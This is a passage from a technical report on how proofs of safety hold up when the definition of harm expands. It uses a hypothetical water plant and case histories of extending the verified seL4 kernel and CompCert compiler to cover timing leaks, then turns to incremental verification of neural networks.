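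AI systems that build their own world models make this kind of mistake too. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI system learn the rules of unfamiliar video games by playing them, write the rules in the proof language Lean, and prove things about the games. The researchers made two levels unwinnable by limiting the number of actions. In all six runs on these levels, the system proved that no legal sequence of actions wins, and the proof checker accepted the proofs. But each proof relied on the minimum number of actions needed to win, and in two runs that minimum was wrong because the system had learned some rules incorrectly. When the researchers told it only that a shorter win existed, it revised the rules and produced new, correct proofs. It redid the proofs without human help, but it had not found the error on its own.

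A plant operator can get such a warning from measurements. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends identifying the assumptions about the environment that a proof relies on and monitoring them while the system runs. Readings from a sensor for the chlorine left in the water would contradict M on the first dirty day, before anyone had thought of organic matter. Similarly, when Pan and colleagues changed the hidden mechanics of one game, the learned rules rejected all 4,031 of the new transitions. However, this kind of monitoring helps only when the new variable affects the old ones. A harm that merely accumulates alongside the old variables, as the by-products do, never makes them depart from the model's predictions.

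Feedback variables also make the model larger. A variable that can change independently of the others multiplies the number of states that can occur by the number of its values, whereas an observer variable adds none. Of the 40,000 states in M′, at most 4,000 can occur, because the by-product band is still computed from the other variables. If the operator added ten independent variables with ten values each to the original 1,000 states, the model would have 10 trillion states. A computer checking a billion states a second could check them all in under three hours, but would need about 32 years if there were fifteen such variables.

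### A new meaning for "harm"

Operators may prefer to summarise a certificate in one sentence, such as "the plant never causes any harm on the list". When the list grows, the wording can stay the same, but its meaning changes. Before the revision, "harm" meant overflow or insufficient disinfection, and 570 states were free of it. After the revision, it also includes excess by-products, and only 530 states are free of it under the simpler by-product formula given earlier. The old theorem is still true under the old definition, but it is too narrow for the new one because it doesn't cover excess by-products.

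The operator has changed the definition of "harm", a word the theory already used. The theory of conservative extensions does not help here, because it guarantees the safety of adding a newly defined word. Whether an old proof is still enough depends on where "harm" appears in the theorem. For example, the old proof that the controller closes the outlet within two steps after any harm covered two kinds of harm. Nobody has yet shown that the controller reacts at all to by-products, which now also count as harms, so the theorem is unproved under the new definition. By contrast, if the old theorem was that the alarm sounds only after a harm, it still holds without further proof, because everything that used to count as a harm still does.

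An operator can give each version of the definition its own name, so that no one mistakes a theorem about the 1974 list for one about the 1979 list. The names show which proofs still have to be done, though they don't reduce the work of doing them.

### Causal definitions of harm

A plant cannot prevent every illness in a town, so its operator might promise only that the plant will not *cause* any. That promise requires a definition of *actual causation*, the relation that holds when one particular event causes another.

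Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) explains why this test is not enough. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, which seems plainly wrong.

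The Halpern-Pearl definition, perhaps the most prominent current one (Halpern and Pass, 2025, *Causality Without Causal Models*), deals with this by testing for dependence under a contingency. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. To keep the same argument from making Billy's throw a cause, the definition also requires that, with the supposed cause in place, the outcome still occurs under the contingency even if some of the other variables return to their actual values.

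Whether this requirement works depends on which variables the model contains. If it contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are symmetrical, so both throws count as causes. Halpern describes a better model that adds variables for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and whether Billy's rock hits it while it is intact. To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we suppose that Suzy does not throw and set "Billy's rock hits" back to its actual value, which is no. The bottle then survives even though Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause.

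The verdict on Billy has changed, although the bottle depends on the two throws exactly as before. Halpern calls an addition to a causal model conservative if every old variable keeps the value it had before, however the other old variables are set. He proves that conservative additions can reverse a causal verdict any number of times. Start with two unrelated events, A and B, both of which happen. Add a variable X that is normally true, and let B fail to happen if A and X are both false. When X is set to false, B depends on A, so A has become a cause of B. Now add a variable Y that normally copies X, and let B also fail to happen if A happens while X and Y disagree. For A to be a cause, the definition requires that B still happen when A happens, X stays false and Y returns to its actual value. B now fails to happen in that case, so A is no longer a cause. Each further pair of variables can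 reverse the verdict twice more.

Halpern calls this result somewhat disconcerting, but he does not think it is a problem in practice. He argues that overlooked variables mostly matter only in highly abnormal circumstances. He therefore ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and accepts a contingency only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Suppose that any situation in which a new variable departs from the value its equation gives is less normal than the actual one. Then a single event that was not a cause stays a non-cause, whatever conservative additions people make. The proof that matters most to the operator, that a particular dosing decision did not cause an illness, therefore survives. A combination of events can still become a cause, but if it later stops being one, it cannot become one again.

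But the condition is strong, as Halpern acknowledges. It amounts to assuming that the value the new variable takes in the actual case is its normal one. On a clean day in October, the river could easily have been full of leaves, so organic matter does not meet the condition.

How much this affects guaranteed safe AI depends on how a specification defines harm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues use a version of the but-for test, while noting that the full definition of causation is more complicated. Under their test, A rather than A′ caused B rather than B′ if B′ would have happened had A′ happened. Halpern also proves that conservative additions preserve the truth of every such statement about the old variables, so they do not change the test's results for those variables. The framework's formal definition of a guaranteed safe system does not mention causation. It permits specifications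 that use the unstable definition, but does not rely on them.

The simple but-for test is also flawed, because it makes the same mistake about Suzy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives another example, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to attack. The refugees would have died either way, so under the but-for test the drone did not cause their deaths. The paper's own definition of harm uses a modified version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which holds other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Halpern's construction does not carry over directly, because it relies on setting X to false when X was in fact true. The modified version's results still depend on the choice of variables, however. In the model with only two throws and a bottle, neither throw on its own counts as a cause, but with the two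 extra variables Suzy's does. Whoever writes a specification has to choose between a stable test that excuses the drone and a more discerning one whose results can change with the model. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) notes that there is still no consensus on a definitive formal definition.

Redefinition is a more serious problem for the framework's appendix than instability. The appendix combines everything that matters about a result into a single "outcome" variable and gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Adding by-products changes what counts as an outcome, so statements about the outcome are no longer statements about an old variable, and Halpern's stability result does not cover them. Suppose the default utility is 0.8 and, on a dirty day, the controller can set a dose of 2 or 4:

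| Dose | Utility, bacteria only | Causes harm? | Utility, bacteria and by-products | Causes harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | yes | 0.6 | no |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.5 | yes |

In this example, an action causes harm if its utility is below the default and the other action would have done better. When by-products are counted in the utility, the action that was harmless becomes harmful and the one that was harmful becomes harmless. A proof that the controller never causes harm because it always sets a dose of 4 was correct under the old definition, but its conclusion is false under the new one, even though knowledge about bacteria has not changed.

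### Information-flow properties

Some promises are about what outsiders can find out. Suppose the utility promises that nobody can tell from its public notices whether a street has a customer on home dialysis. Checking this promise requires comparing runs of the system that differ in the secret to see whether they look the same from outside, because a single run cannot show whether the promise is kept. Computer scientists call properties of whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*, and those that rule out this kind of leak are versions of *noninterference*. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow hyperproperties in safety specifications.

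The projection theorem covers events within single runs, and its conclusion can fail for hyperproperties. Suppose M allows a street's notice to go out in the morning or the evening, because the modellers did not know the order in which the plant's computer runs its jobs. Either time is possible whether or not the street has a dialysis customer, so nobody can tell from the time whether it has one, and the verifier proves the privacy promise. Later the operator adds late flood warnings to the list of harms, and the modellers include the computer's job queue in M′. The computer prints dialysis warnings first, so streets with a dialysis customer get their public notices in the evening and other streets get theirs in the morning. Every behaviour of M′ projects to a behaviour of M, so the proofs about overflow still hold. But the privacy promise is now false, because anyone who notes the time of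 a notice can tell whether the street has a dialysis customer.

*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces this "refinement paradox" to work by Jacob in 1989. A *refinement* is a more detailed version of a specification that allows no new behaviour, and Jacob showed that a valid refinement can reveal a secret that the specification hid. The paradox also occurs in ordinary software. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program whose parts share a stack, which returns the most recently added item first. The program keeps its secret with an idealised stack, but when programmers replace that stack with a published algorithm that refines it, someone who controls the order in which the parts run can make the program leak the secret.

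*Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) explains that refinement preserves properties that only forbid certain groups of runs, since removing runs cannot create a forbidden group. The promise about notices, however, requires certain runs to exist. For every run with a dialysis customer, there must be a run without one that looks the same. The promise fails for M′ because the runs removed from M include these matching ones.

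A pessimistic model includes runs that the real plant never produces. These extra runs make it harder to prove that overflow can't happen, but they make secrecy easier to prove because they count as innocent explanations for what an observer sees. The privacy proof may therefore have been wrong about the real plant from the start.

A model can also gain a detail that outsiders can observe. Timing is the usual example, including in verified operating systems. If M had included the text of each notice but not its time, and the time were then added, the old theorem that the text reveals nothing would still be true, but it would not cover what the time reveals.

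Engineers can limit the re-proving by using *unwinding conditions*, which reduce noninterference to two checks on single steps. An action that an observer should not notice must leave everything the observer can see unchanged, and two states that look alike to the observer must still look alike after the same action. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) applies these conditions to small operating systems that keep the programs on one machine apart. If the old model passes both checks and the new one refines it, engineers need to prove the checks only for the new state variables. If a refinement adds no variables or events, security carries over without further proof. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) goes further by including the preservation of these conditions in its definition of a secure refinement.

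The checks are stricter than the promise about notices. M would fail the second check, because in M two identical states can lead to notices at different times. The modellers would have had to find out about the job queue before the first certification, which would have taken more work at the start but prevented the later failure.

### Conflicting requirements

The requirements for avoiding a new harm can also conflict with those for avoiding the old ones. In the simpler model, where by-products depend only on the tank level and the dose, flows of 9 and 10 require dose 5, but dose 5 is unacceptable at tank levels 16 to 19. No dose is acceptable for these eight combinations of level and flow.

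The controller can avoid them by reducing the flow, but the tank drains more slowly. Suppose the river adds up to five levels of water per step and the plant drains half a level for each unit of flow, rounded down. If preventing overflow is the only requirement, the controller can meet it from all 19 levels below the top by keeping the flow at 10, which drains as much as the river can add. Without the overflow requirement, the controller can also meet the two chemical requirements from all 19 levels, for instance with flow 6 and dose 3.

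Of the 19 levels, the plant can avoid all the harms only from levels 1 to 15, where flow 10 with dose 5 stops the tank from rising and keeps by-products within the limit. It cannot do so from level 16. Flow 9 or 10 requires dose 5, and if the river is high the tank stays at 16 or above, which breaks the by-product limit. At any lower flow the plant drains at most four levels, so the river can raise the tank by one level per step until it overflows.

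According to *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (2013), a set of states yields a safe controller if it includes every starting state, contains only acceptable states, and allows the controller to keep the system inside it whatever the environment does. When two sets both meet these conditions, their intersection still includes every starting state and contains only states acceptable under both specifications. But the controller may need one action to stay in the first set and a different action to stay in the second. *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that this problem does not arise if a single controller keeps the system in both sets. An operator can therefore safely combine two proofs about the same S, but cannot design for each harm separately and assume the designs will be compatible.

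Control engineers often run into this problem when they use *control barrier functions*, which turn each safety requirement into a condition on what the controller may do at each moment. Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, give the example of a vehicle heading into the corner between two walls. Because its acceleration is limited, it can satisfy the condition for either wall alone but not for both at once. They point out that engineers can design for one requirement at a time if the requirements involve separate controls, or if only one of them matters at any moment. Otherwise engineers have to design for all of them together, so adding a new harm can mean reworking the design for the earlier ones.

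Their method avoids this by designing for each requirement with only part of the available control, so that under certain conditions enough is left to satisfy all of them at once. An operator could use the same idea to reserve some control for harms that nobody has discovered yet, but the plant would have to run more cautiously from the start. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves that for one fairly general class of systems, upper and lower limits on several outputs never conflict. The result does not yet account for limits on the controls, such as the acceleration limit that trapped the vehicle in the corner.

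Conflicts can be frequent when many requirements apply at once. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated groups of robots that had to avoid harming one another, and at roughly half of all control steps no action satisfied every condition. Dividing responsibility among the robots better cut this to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. Their method also identified, in 94% of 52 cases, an interaction whose relaxation made a solution possible again. The robots had many moving neighbours, so these rates are weak evidence about water plants, but an operator could use a similar diagnosis to identify which guarantee to reconsider.

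When there is a conflict, some of the old work remains useful. The plant can avoid all the harms together only from states where it can avoid each one separately, so the search can start from the states that meet this condition. In the plant, it starts with 19 levels and removes levels 19, 18, 17 and 16 in turn. But searching for a controller takes more computation than checking one, because the verifier may have to try all 50 combinations of flow and dose in each state. The check that the requirements are compatible also has to run again for every harm that brings a new requirement, whereas *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) describes running it once, before the controller goes into use.

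If the old controller S let the tank rise to level 18 before opening the outlet fully, the new controller S′ has to act by level 15. The old guarantees about overflow and disinfection are then unproved for S′, unless it takes only actions the old proofs allowed.

There may also be no suitable S′. On the dirtiest days, organic matter limits the flow to 4, which drains two levels per step. If the river adds five, the tank gains three levels per step and overflows within seven steps, wherever it started. If the model allows these conditions to last seven steps, no controller can keep both old promises, and further proof work cannot change that. The operator has to build a spillway, find evidence that the conditions never last that long, or ask people to accept a weaker promise.

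## Case histories of extending the verified systems seL4 and CompCert

None of these results gives the working time that re-verification takes. That work is best documented for two pieces of verified software that researchers later extended. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. CompCert is a compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. In both cases, researchers eventually set out to cover timing leaks, a harm the original models had no variable for.

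Two systems make a small and unrepresentative sample. The group that built the seL4 kernel did most of the work on extending it, and the people who extended CompCert were specialists who chose the new property themselves. Researchers also tend to publish the extensions that worked. An operator with ordinary staff would probably need more effort. Neither system is an AI, and neither acts on a river or a town, so nobody had to measure how chlorine turns into something toxic. People wrote these proofs largely by hand, so the effort of an extension relative to the original proof is likely to be a better guide to future work than the number of person-years.

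### What changes to seL4 cost

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the first proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse and 11 into seL4 itself.

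The team changed the kernel several times while verifying it, and noted what each change did to the proof:

| Change | Size of the change | Design and coding | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations that users cannot observe | Small | Not reported | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new call that runs a fixed, short sequence of existing calls | Small | One day | Under one person-week |
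| Interrupts, address spaces and page tables for ARM processors | 12% of existing code modified, 37% added | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years, or 32% of earlier verification time |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | Not reported | About one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

The last two rows show that code size is a poor predictor of proof work. Reply capabilities changed about a tenth as much code as the interrupts and address spaces did, but took more than half as much work to re-verify.

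A capability in seL4 is a token that gives a program the right to use something, such as a region of memory. A reply capability is a single-use right to answer a message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after the answer. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many conditions, and the kernel had previously done both in a few tightly controlled places. Reply capabilities made it do both during ordinary message passing, so the team had to prove the conditions for many new paths through the code. Where some conditions turned out to be false, the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, and any changed invariant had to be proved for the whole kernel.

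Klein and colleagues say that they cannot quantify the cost of change in general, and four examples from one project are too few to establish a formula. But the examples do fit a simple calculation.

### Why the work multiplies

Suppose a system has m operations and k invariants. To prove that the invariants always hold, one must show that each operation preserves each invariant, assuming all k invariants hold before the operation runs. That makes m × k proof obligations. seL4 had over 150 invariants in 2009, so with 20 operations (an invented figure) it would have over 20 × 150 = 3,000 obligations.

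A new invariant adds m obligations, because every existing operation has to preserve it, including operations that nobody has touched for years. Klein and colleagues make this point about interrupts and address spaces: the old invariants needed only minor adjustment, but the new ones had to hold across all the kernel's operations. A new operation adds k obligations. Adding a operations and b invariants together adds

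*ak + bm + ab.*

Adding 5 operations and 30 invariants creates 750 + 600 + 150 = 1,500 new obligations. Obligations grow by 50%, although the system has 25% more operations and 20% more invariants.

None of these additions invalidates the proofs of the 3,000 old obligations. Each obligation can now assume an extra invariant, which only makes it easier to prove. Weakening an old invariant takes more work. Its own 20 obligations need new proofs, and the proofs of any of the other 2,980 may have relied on the part that no longer holds. This is probably why reply capabilities took so much work for their size.

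As the list of harms grows, the number of proof obligations each new harm adds stays constant or rises slowly. If each harm needs only one new invariant and no new operation, it adds m obligations. If each harm also needs a new operation, such as flushing a pipe, the nth harm adds m + k + 2n − 1. In the example, that is 171 obligations for the first harm and 189 for the tenth.

The obligations also differ greatly in difficulty. In most cases an operation never touches the data that an invariant describes, and a computer can often prove these cases automatically. For the invariants about the types of objects in memory, Klein and colleagues found only two operations hard, removing an object and reusing its memory for an object of another type. Even so, invariants took more than six person-years, or 80% of the effort in the longer of the proof's two stages.

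### New security properties for the same kernel

The changes in the table gave the kernel new functions. Later work on seL4 is more like adding harms to a list, because it added guarantees about functions the kernel already had.

One of these properties is integrity, which means no program can change data it lacks permission to write to. Matichuk and Murray report in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs* that the proofs of integrity and a related property took under 10 person-months. They put the kernel's first proof at about 25 person-years, somewhat above the 2009 figure, so the new proofs took about a thirtieth of the effort. The team proved the new properties about the abstract specification, which is much shorter than the C code, and could reuse the invariants from the first proof. Since every behaviour of the C code is also a behaviour of the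 specification, the results also hold for the code.

Confidentiality, the guarantee that one program cannot learn another's secrets, was harder to add because the abstract specification left some choices open. For instance, it allowed the scheduler to run any program that was ready, so a scheduler that based its choice on a secret would have satisfied it. As the dialysis example showed, filling in such a choice can break confidentiality. The team therefore needed a specification that fixed these choices, and needed the old results to hold for it too.

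The original specification left only three kinds of choice open: which program runs next, which identifier a new address space gets, and the order in which the kernel deletes capabilities. A separate specification that fixed these choices would have repeated about 98% of the original's 5,500 lines. The team would also have had to prove that the two specifications agreed, and update that proof whenever the kernel changed.

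Matichuk and Murray instead left parts of the original specification to be filled in later. Their small example is a program that hands out numbered resources. The old specification lets it hand out any free number. The extensible one adds state of unspecified type and a placeholder for a rule that uses this state to narrow the choice. One version of the rule keeps a list and always takes the first number on it. A guard checks that the rule has picked from the free numbers. If it has not, the specification allows any free number, as before.

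The guard makes the projection theorem's condition true by construction, so the old results still hold whatever anyone puts in the slots. Making the specification extensible required changing about 2% of it and about 1,000 of the 65,000 lines of existing proof (1.5%).

These figures cover only the work of maintaining the old proofs, not the work of proving confidentiality. They also predate a new scheduler, which the team was designing at the time so that its decisions would not leak secrets. Confidentiality therefore required changing the system as well as the specification.

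Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, look back on a proof that had grown to a million lines and covered three processor architectures. A server automatically re-checks the proofs whenever someone changes the code. They credit abstraction with much of the proof's robustness, because a proof that doesn't refer to a detail can't break when that detail changes. But choosing what to hide takes foresight, and they warn that a change that breaks the abstraction can require a lot of work. Their examples of features that fit badly with the abstraction include support for several processor cores.

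### Timing leaks in seL4

Klein, Andronick and colleagues state in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the confidentiality proof does not rule out timing leaks. They list instruction timing and the processor's caches among the things the kernel's model omits.

Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor, and one of them has a secret. When the program with the secret reads its own memory, it pushes some of the other program's data out of the cache. The other program then finds that some of its reads are slow, and can work out which parts of memory the first program used. Neither program has read anything without permission, so the old guarantee still holds. As with chlorine by-products, a situation with the harm and one without it look identical in the model.

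According to the *Time Protection* project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the first paper on the remedy appeared in August 2018, and a three-year grant to verify it ran from 2019 to 2021. The proof was still unfinished in September 2026.

Some of the delay came from hardware. The kernel has to divide the larger caches between programs, and when it switches programs it must empty the smaller ones and wait until a fixed time. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the common processors the group tested had no instructions for emptying many of these components, so software could not close some of the leaks. The group had tried filling a cache with known data instead. Proving that this works requires an exact model of which data the cache discards, which manufacturers are unlikely to publish. The group therefore needed different hardware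 before it could make the new promise, and it now works with an open processor design that has the missing features.

The original plan also broke existing proofs. Under that plan, the kernel's abstract model would keep a running set of every memory address the kernel touched, and the team would prove that the set stayed within the current program's share of memory. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that about 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired some of the damage: 245 in the proofs of the kernel's invariants, 94 in those about access control and 346 in those about information flow. The team expected more at the lower levels of the proof.

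The result is surprising because the set only records what the kernel does, so it looks like an observer variable, which should leave the old results true. Sison attributes the result to the many old proofs that relied on nothing changing. For example, reading a memory address changes nothing in the old model but adds an address to the set in the new one. A statement that the operation "leaves the state unchanged" is then false, although it is still true of every variable in the old model. People have to reword the statement and repair whatever relied on it.

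So a result can remain true after an addition even though its proof no longer checks. An operator who counted failed proofs would overestimate how many guarantees had become false, but would still have to repair the proofs.

The team has since dropped the running set. Each program now has a fixed set of addresses, and the team is proving a new invariant, that the kernel's references never point outside that set. The set doesn't change as the kernel runs, so the old statements stay true as written. According to the abstract of Sison's talk, this removed the main cause of the breakages. The team must prove that every operation preserves the new invariant, but it avoids hundreds of repairs.

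Two honours theses from November 2025 contain much of the groundwork. Nair worked on the invariant in *Updating L4v invariants to aid time protection proofs*, and Liang worked on carrying the result down to the C code in *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. Nobody has published a total in person-years. Eight calendar years may represent much less work than it sounds if students did a good part of it.

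Even the finished proof will at first cover only programs that do not communicate. Suppose one program may send data to another through shared memory but must learn nothing in return. When the receiver reads the data, it changes the cache's contents, and the sender can detect this. The group has built and tested ways to prevent this leak, but proving that they work is a later step.

### Timing leakage in CompCert

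Researchers extended CompCert's verification to cover a simpler version of the same harm, with much less trouble. CompCert translates a program in 20 passes. Each pass rewrites the program a little and has its own proof, and a general theorem combines these proofs. The whole proof has about 100,000 lines and took six person-years. It shows that the translated program does only what the original program could have done.

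Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, wanted CompCert to preserve another property, which cryptographers call constant time. A program has this property if secrets never influence which branch it takes or which memory addresses it uses. Despite its name, the property does not concern measured time, but it serves as a proxy that spares the researchers from modeling a cache.

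A correct compiler can introduce branches that depend on secret data. CompCert converted some unsigned integers to floating-point numbers by first testing whether the integer was below 2^31, because the processor has no single instruction for the conversion. If the integer was secret, the compiled program branched on a secret, although its output was right. This violated the new requirement, so Barthe and colleagues had to change the compiler to replace such branches with instructions that compute both results and keep one.

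They then had to add leakage to the model. CompCert's proofs describe each run of a program by a *trace*, the list of its inputs and outputs. Barthe and colleagues introduced a new kind of entry that records the outcome of every branch test and the address of every memory access and every function the program calls. Deleting the new entries gives back the original trace, so leakage is an observer variable.

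The new kind of event in CompCert caused few breakages, unlike seL4's running set, probably because it was added to the traces. CompCert's definitions and lemmas about traces already worked for lists of events in general, so they also worked for lists that included the new kind. This generality made room for a new harm, although the earlier developers had not intended it to.

The new promise is that two runs which differ only in their secrets produce the same leakage. Because it compares two runs, an ordinary compiler proof, which compares one run of the original program with one run of the translation, does not establish it. Proving it directly would mean following four runs at once. Barthe and colleagues found a way to avoid this for most passes. If the translation's leakage can be computed from the original's leakage, using nothing that depends on a secret, then whenever two runs of the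 original leak the same, so do the two runs of the translation. This needs only a somewhat stronger version of the existing proof, and how much stronger depends on what the pass does to leakage:

| Effect of the pass on leakage | Passes | Proof work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Reuse the old script |
| Removes some entries | 5 | Reuse most of the old script, and show that no secret affects what the pass removes |
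| Moves data to other addresses | 2 | Adapt the old script so that it computes the new addresses explicitly, and show that no secret affects them |
| Changes entries in other predictable ways | 3 | Use a more general form of the same method |
| Reverses some branch tests | 1 | Write a proof about four runs |

Common subexpression elimination, for example, avoids computing the same thing twice. It may replace a read from memory with a value the processor already holds, which removes an entry from the trace. The old proof script covers every instruction that the pass doesn't change. For the others, the researchers had to show that an entry disappears, which was generally easy. They also had to predict how many steps the translated program takes for each original step, which could require a close reading of the old proof. They describe the one proof about four runs as not especially pleasant.

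The extension added about 6,000 lines of definitions and 7,500 lines of proof, a 14% increase. It took about half a person-year, roughly a twelfth of the effort of the original proof. Programs compiled with the modified compiler ran 1.45% slower on average.

### What the CompCert extension left out

Barthe and colleagues would have had to do more work to cover all 20 of CompCert's passes. Their guarantee that compilation preserves constant time applies to 17. They removed the first pass, which settles the order of evaluation where C leaves it open, so the guarantee starts from a restricted form of C. Two other passes have no proof that they preserve constant time. Proving this for one of them would have required expressions to produce leakage, which the researchers call a large endeavour. The other removes unused global variables, and the proof would have involved reasoning about a notoriously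 awkward part of CompCert.

The modified compiler also rejects some programs that the original accepted. It does not support switch statements, which choose among many cases, or functions that take or return whole data structures. The work covers one processor family, while CompCert supports four.

Cryptographic code can do without the missing features, so leaving them out was sensible. An operator whose system people already depend on could not drop features so freely. The half person-year is therefore the effort needed to add the new kind of harm where it was easiest to add, and it excludes some of the hardest work, which the researchers put off.

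The CompCert work also assumed that programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same run. In *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) call the work impressive but object that this assumption leaves a fundamental question unanswered. Many programs that handle secrets leave some choices to the compiler, such as where in memory to put temporary data. Two runs with the same inputs may then use different addresses, so a definition that requires equal leakage would reject such a program even if it revealed no secrets.

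Conoly and colleagues instead define the property through a function. Suppose a program reads a username u, which it may leak, and a passphrase s, which it may not. The program is safe if there is a single function f such that its leakage is f(u) for every u and every s. If f could differ for each s, it could return the passphrase, and every program would pass. Conoly and colleagues also let the leakage depend on the compiler's choices, but require that the compiler not use secrets to make them.

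Researchers proved the new property for another verified compiler, Bedrock2, down to processor instructions, but only for programs that finish. The CompCert theorem remains true for the programs it covers, but it took five years for anyone to work out what the guarantee should mean for other programs. The delay came from defining the harm.

Proof methods have also improved. In *Non-interference Preserving Optimising Compilation*, Rosemann, Hack and Garg (2025) replace most proofs about four runs with a proof about one original run and one translated run. They applied this method to a pass much like the unpleasant one in CompCert, but in a far simpler language, so the two efforts are not comparable. Their method also handles some programs that branch on secrets, which the earlier method could not.

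They also show that whether a compiler pass is safe can depend on the exact definition of a leak. In their example, a program tests a secret and then, on either branch, writes 1 and later 2 to a public variable. The compiler deletes one unnecessary write from each branch, leaving only the 2 on one and only the 1 on the other. An attacker who sees the values learns the secret, but one who sees only which variable is written learns nothing. If an operator later counts values as leaks, a pass that was safe becomes unsafe even though the compiler hasn't changed.

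### Speculative execution

By the time of the CompCert extension, researchers already knew of a leak that the extension's model did not include. When a processor reaches a branch, it predicts which way the program will go and starts executing that path before the outcome is known. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in the cache. In a Spectre attack, made public in 2018, the attacker trains the processor to predict wrongly so that it runs instructions that leave traces of a secret in the cache.

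*Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to the basic form of this attack. The attacker now controls how the processor guesses at each step of a run. Unlike leakage, a guess is a feedback variable, because it determines what the processor does next. The new model therefore includes runs that the old one ruled out, such as one that skips a loop the program always executes.

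The consequences appear in Jasmin, a language for cryptographic programs whose compiler already had a proof that it preserves constant time. In one example, a program stores a secret in a temporary array and later reads it for the last time. The program then creates a second array, fills it with zeros in a loop, and uses its first entry as a memory address. To save space, the compiler puts the second array where the first one was. In the old model this is harmless, because the loop overwrites the secret before anything reads it. But an attacker can make the processor skip the loop. The first entry then still contains the secret, the processor uses it as an address, and the secret leaks through the cache.

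Jasmin's earlier theorem still holds for ordinary constant time, but the corresponding claim about the compiler is false for the stronger property. Arranz Olmos and colleagues chose to tighten the rules for programmers rather than forbid the compiler to reuse memory. Programmers must now assume that an attacker controls whatever a program reads from memory it has not yet filled. The example program no longer counts as safe under these rules, so its author has to add protection.

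With that change, they proved that nine passes preserve the stronger property. The proof is for a small compiler modelled on Jasmin's, and the full Jasmin compiler has not yet been proved to preserve it. They also updated the tool that checks Jasmin programs, and found that they could fix every program in an existing cryptographic library with little effort and no loss of speed. They do not report how long the proof took, so it can't be compared with CompCert's half person-year.

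*Granite* (2026) notes that researchers keep discovering new timing attacks despite years of countermeasures. It instead lists in a contract what a processor may reveal through timing, and proves that the processor's design reveals nothing else. A timing leak that nobody has thought of would violate the contract if it arises from something the design describes. The operator of a water plant could likewise list the substances that the plant may add to the water and forbid all others. That would have ruled out chlorine's by-products before anyone knew they were toxic, but only if the model of the plant had included the reaction that produces them.

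## Benchmark tests of incremental verification

People guided most of the seL4 and CompCert proofs by hand, so the effort of extending them was measured in person-years. Some verifiers instead search for proofs automatically. Researchers can make a small change to a problem and time such a verifier twice, once from scratch and once with results saved from an earlier run. Reusing saved results is called *incremental verification*. These tests allow cleaner comparisons than case histories because both runs use the same problem and the same computer. But researchers choose the change, and they have rarely chosen one that resembles adding a new kind of harm.

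### How a verifier splits a neural network into cases

Suppose the controller in the invented water plant is a neural network. Each of its basic units, called neurons, computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU neuron, the type that verifiers handle best, is *active* if the sum is positive and outputs that sum. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. For any fixed combination of active and inactive neurons, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so a computer can find the output's largest and smallest values exactly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, far too many to try.

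*Branch and bound* avoids trying most of them. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Neuron A outputs x when x is positive, neuron B outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier has to prove that the total never exceeds 1.

The verifier starts with a rough bound. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 2. This bound is too loose because A and B are never active together. The verifier then considers separately the cases where A is active and inactive. If A is active, x is positive, so B outputs zero and the total is at most 1. If A is inactive, the total is B's output, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim.

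In a larger network, some cases remain unresolved after a split, so the verifier splits them again on other neurons, building a tree of cases. It stops when rough bounds have settled every case at the leaves of the tree, or when it finds an input that violates the claim. The running time depends heavily on which neurons it splits first, and it has only rules of thumb for choosing them.

### Reusing the case tree for a changed network

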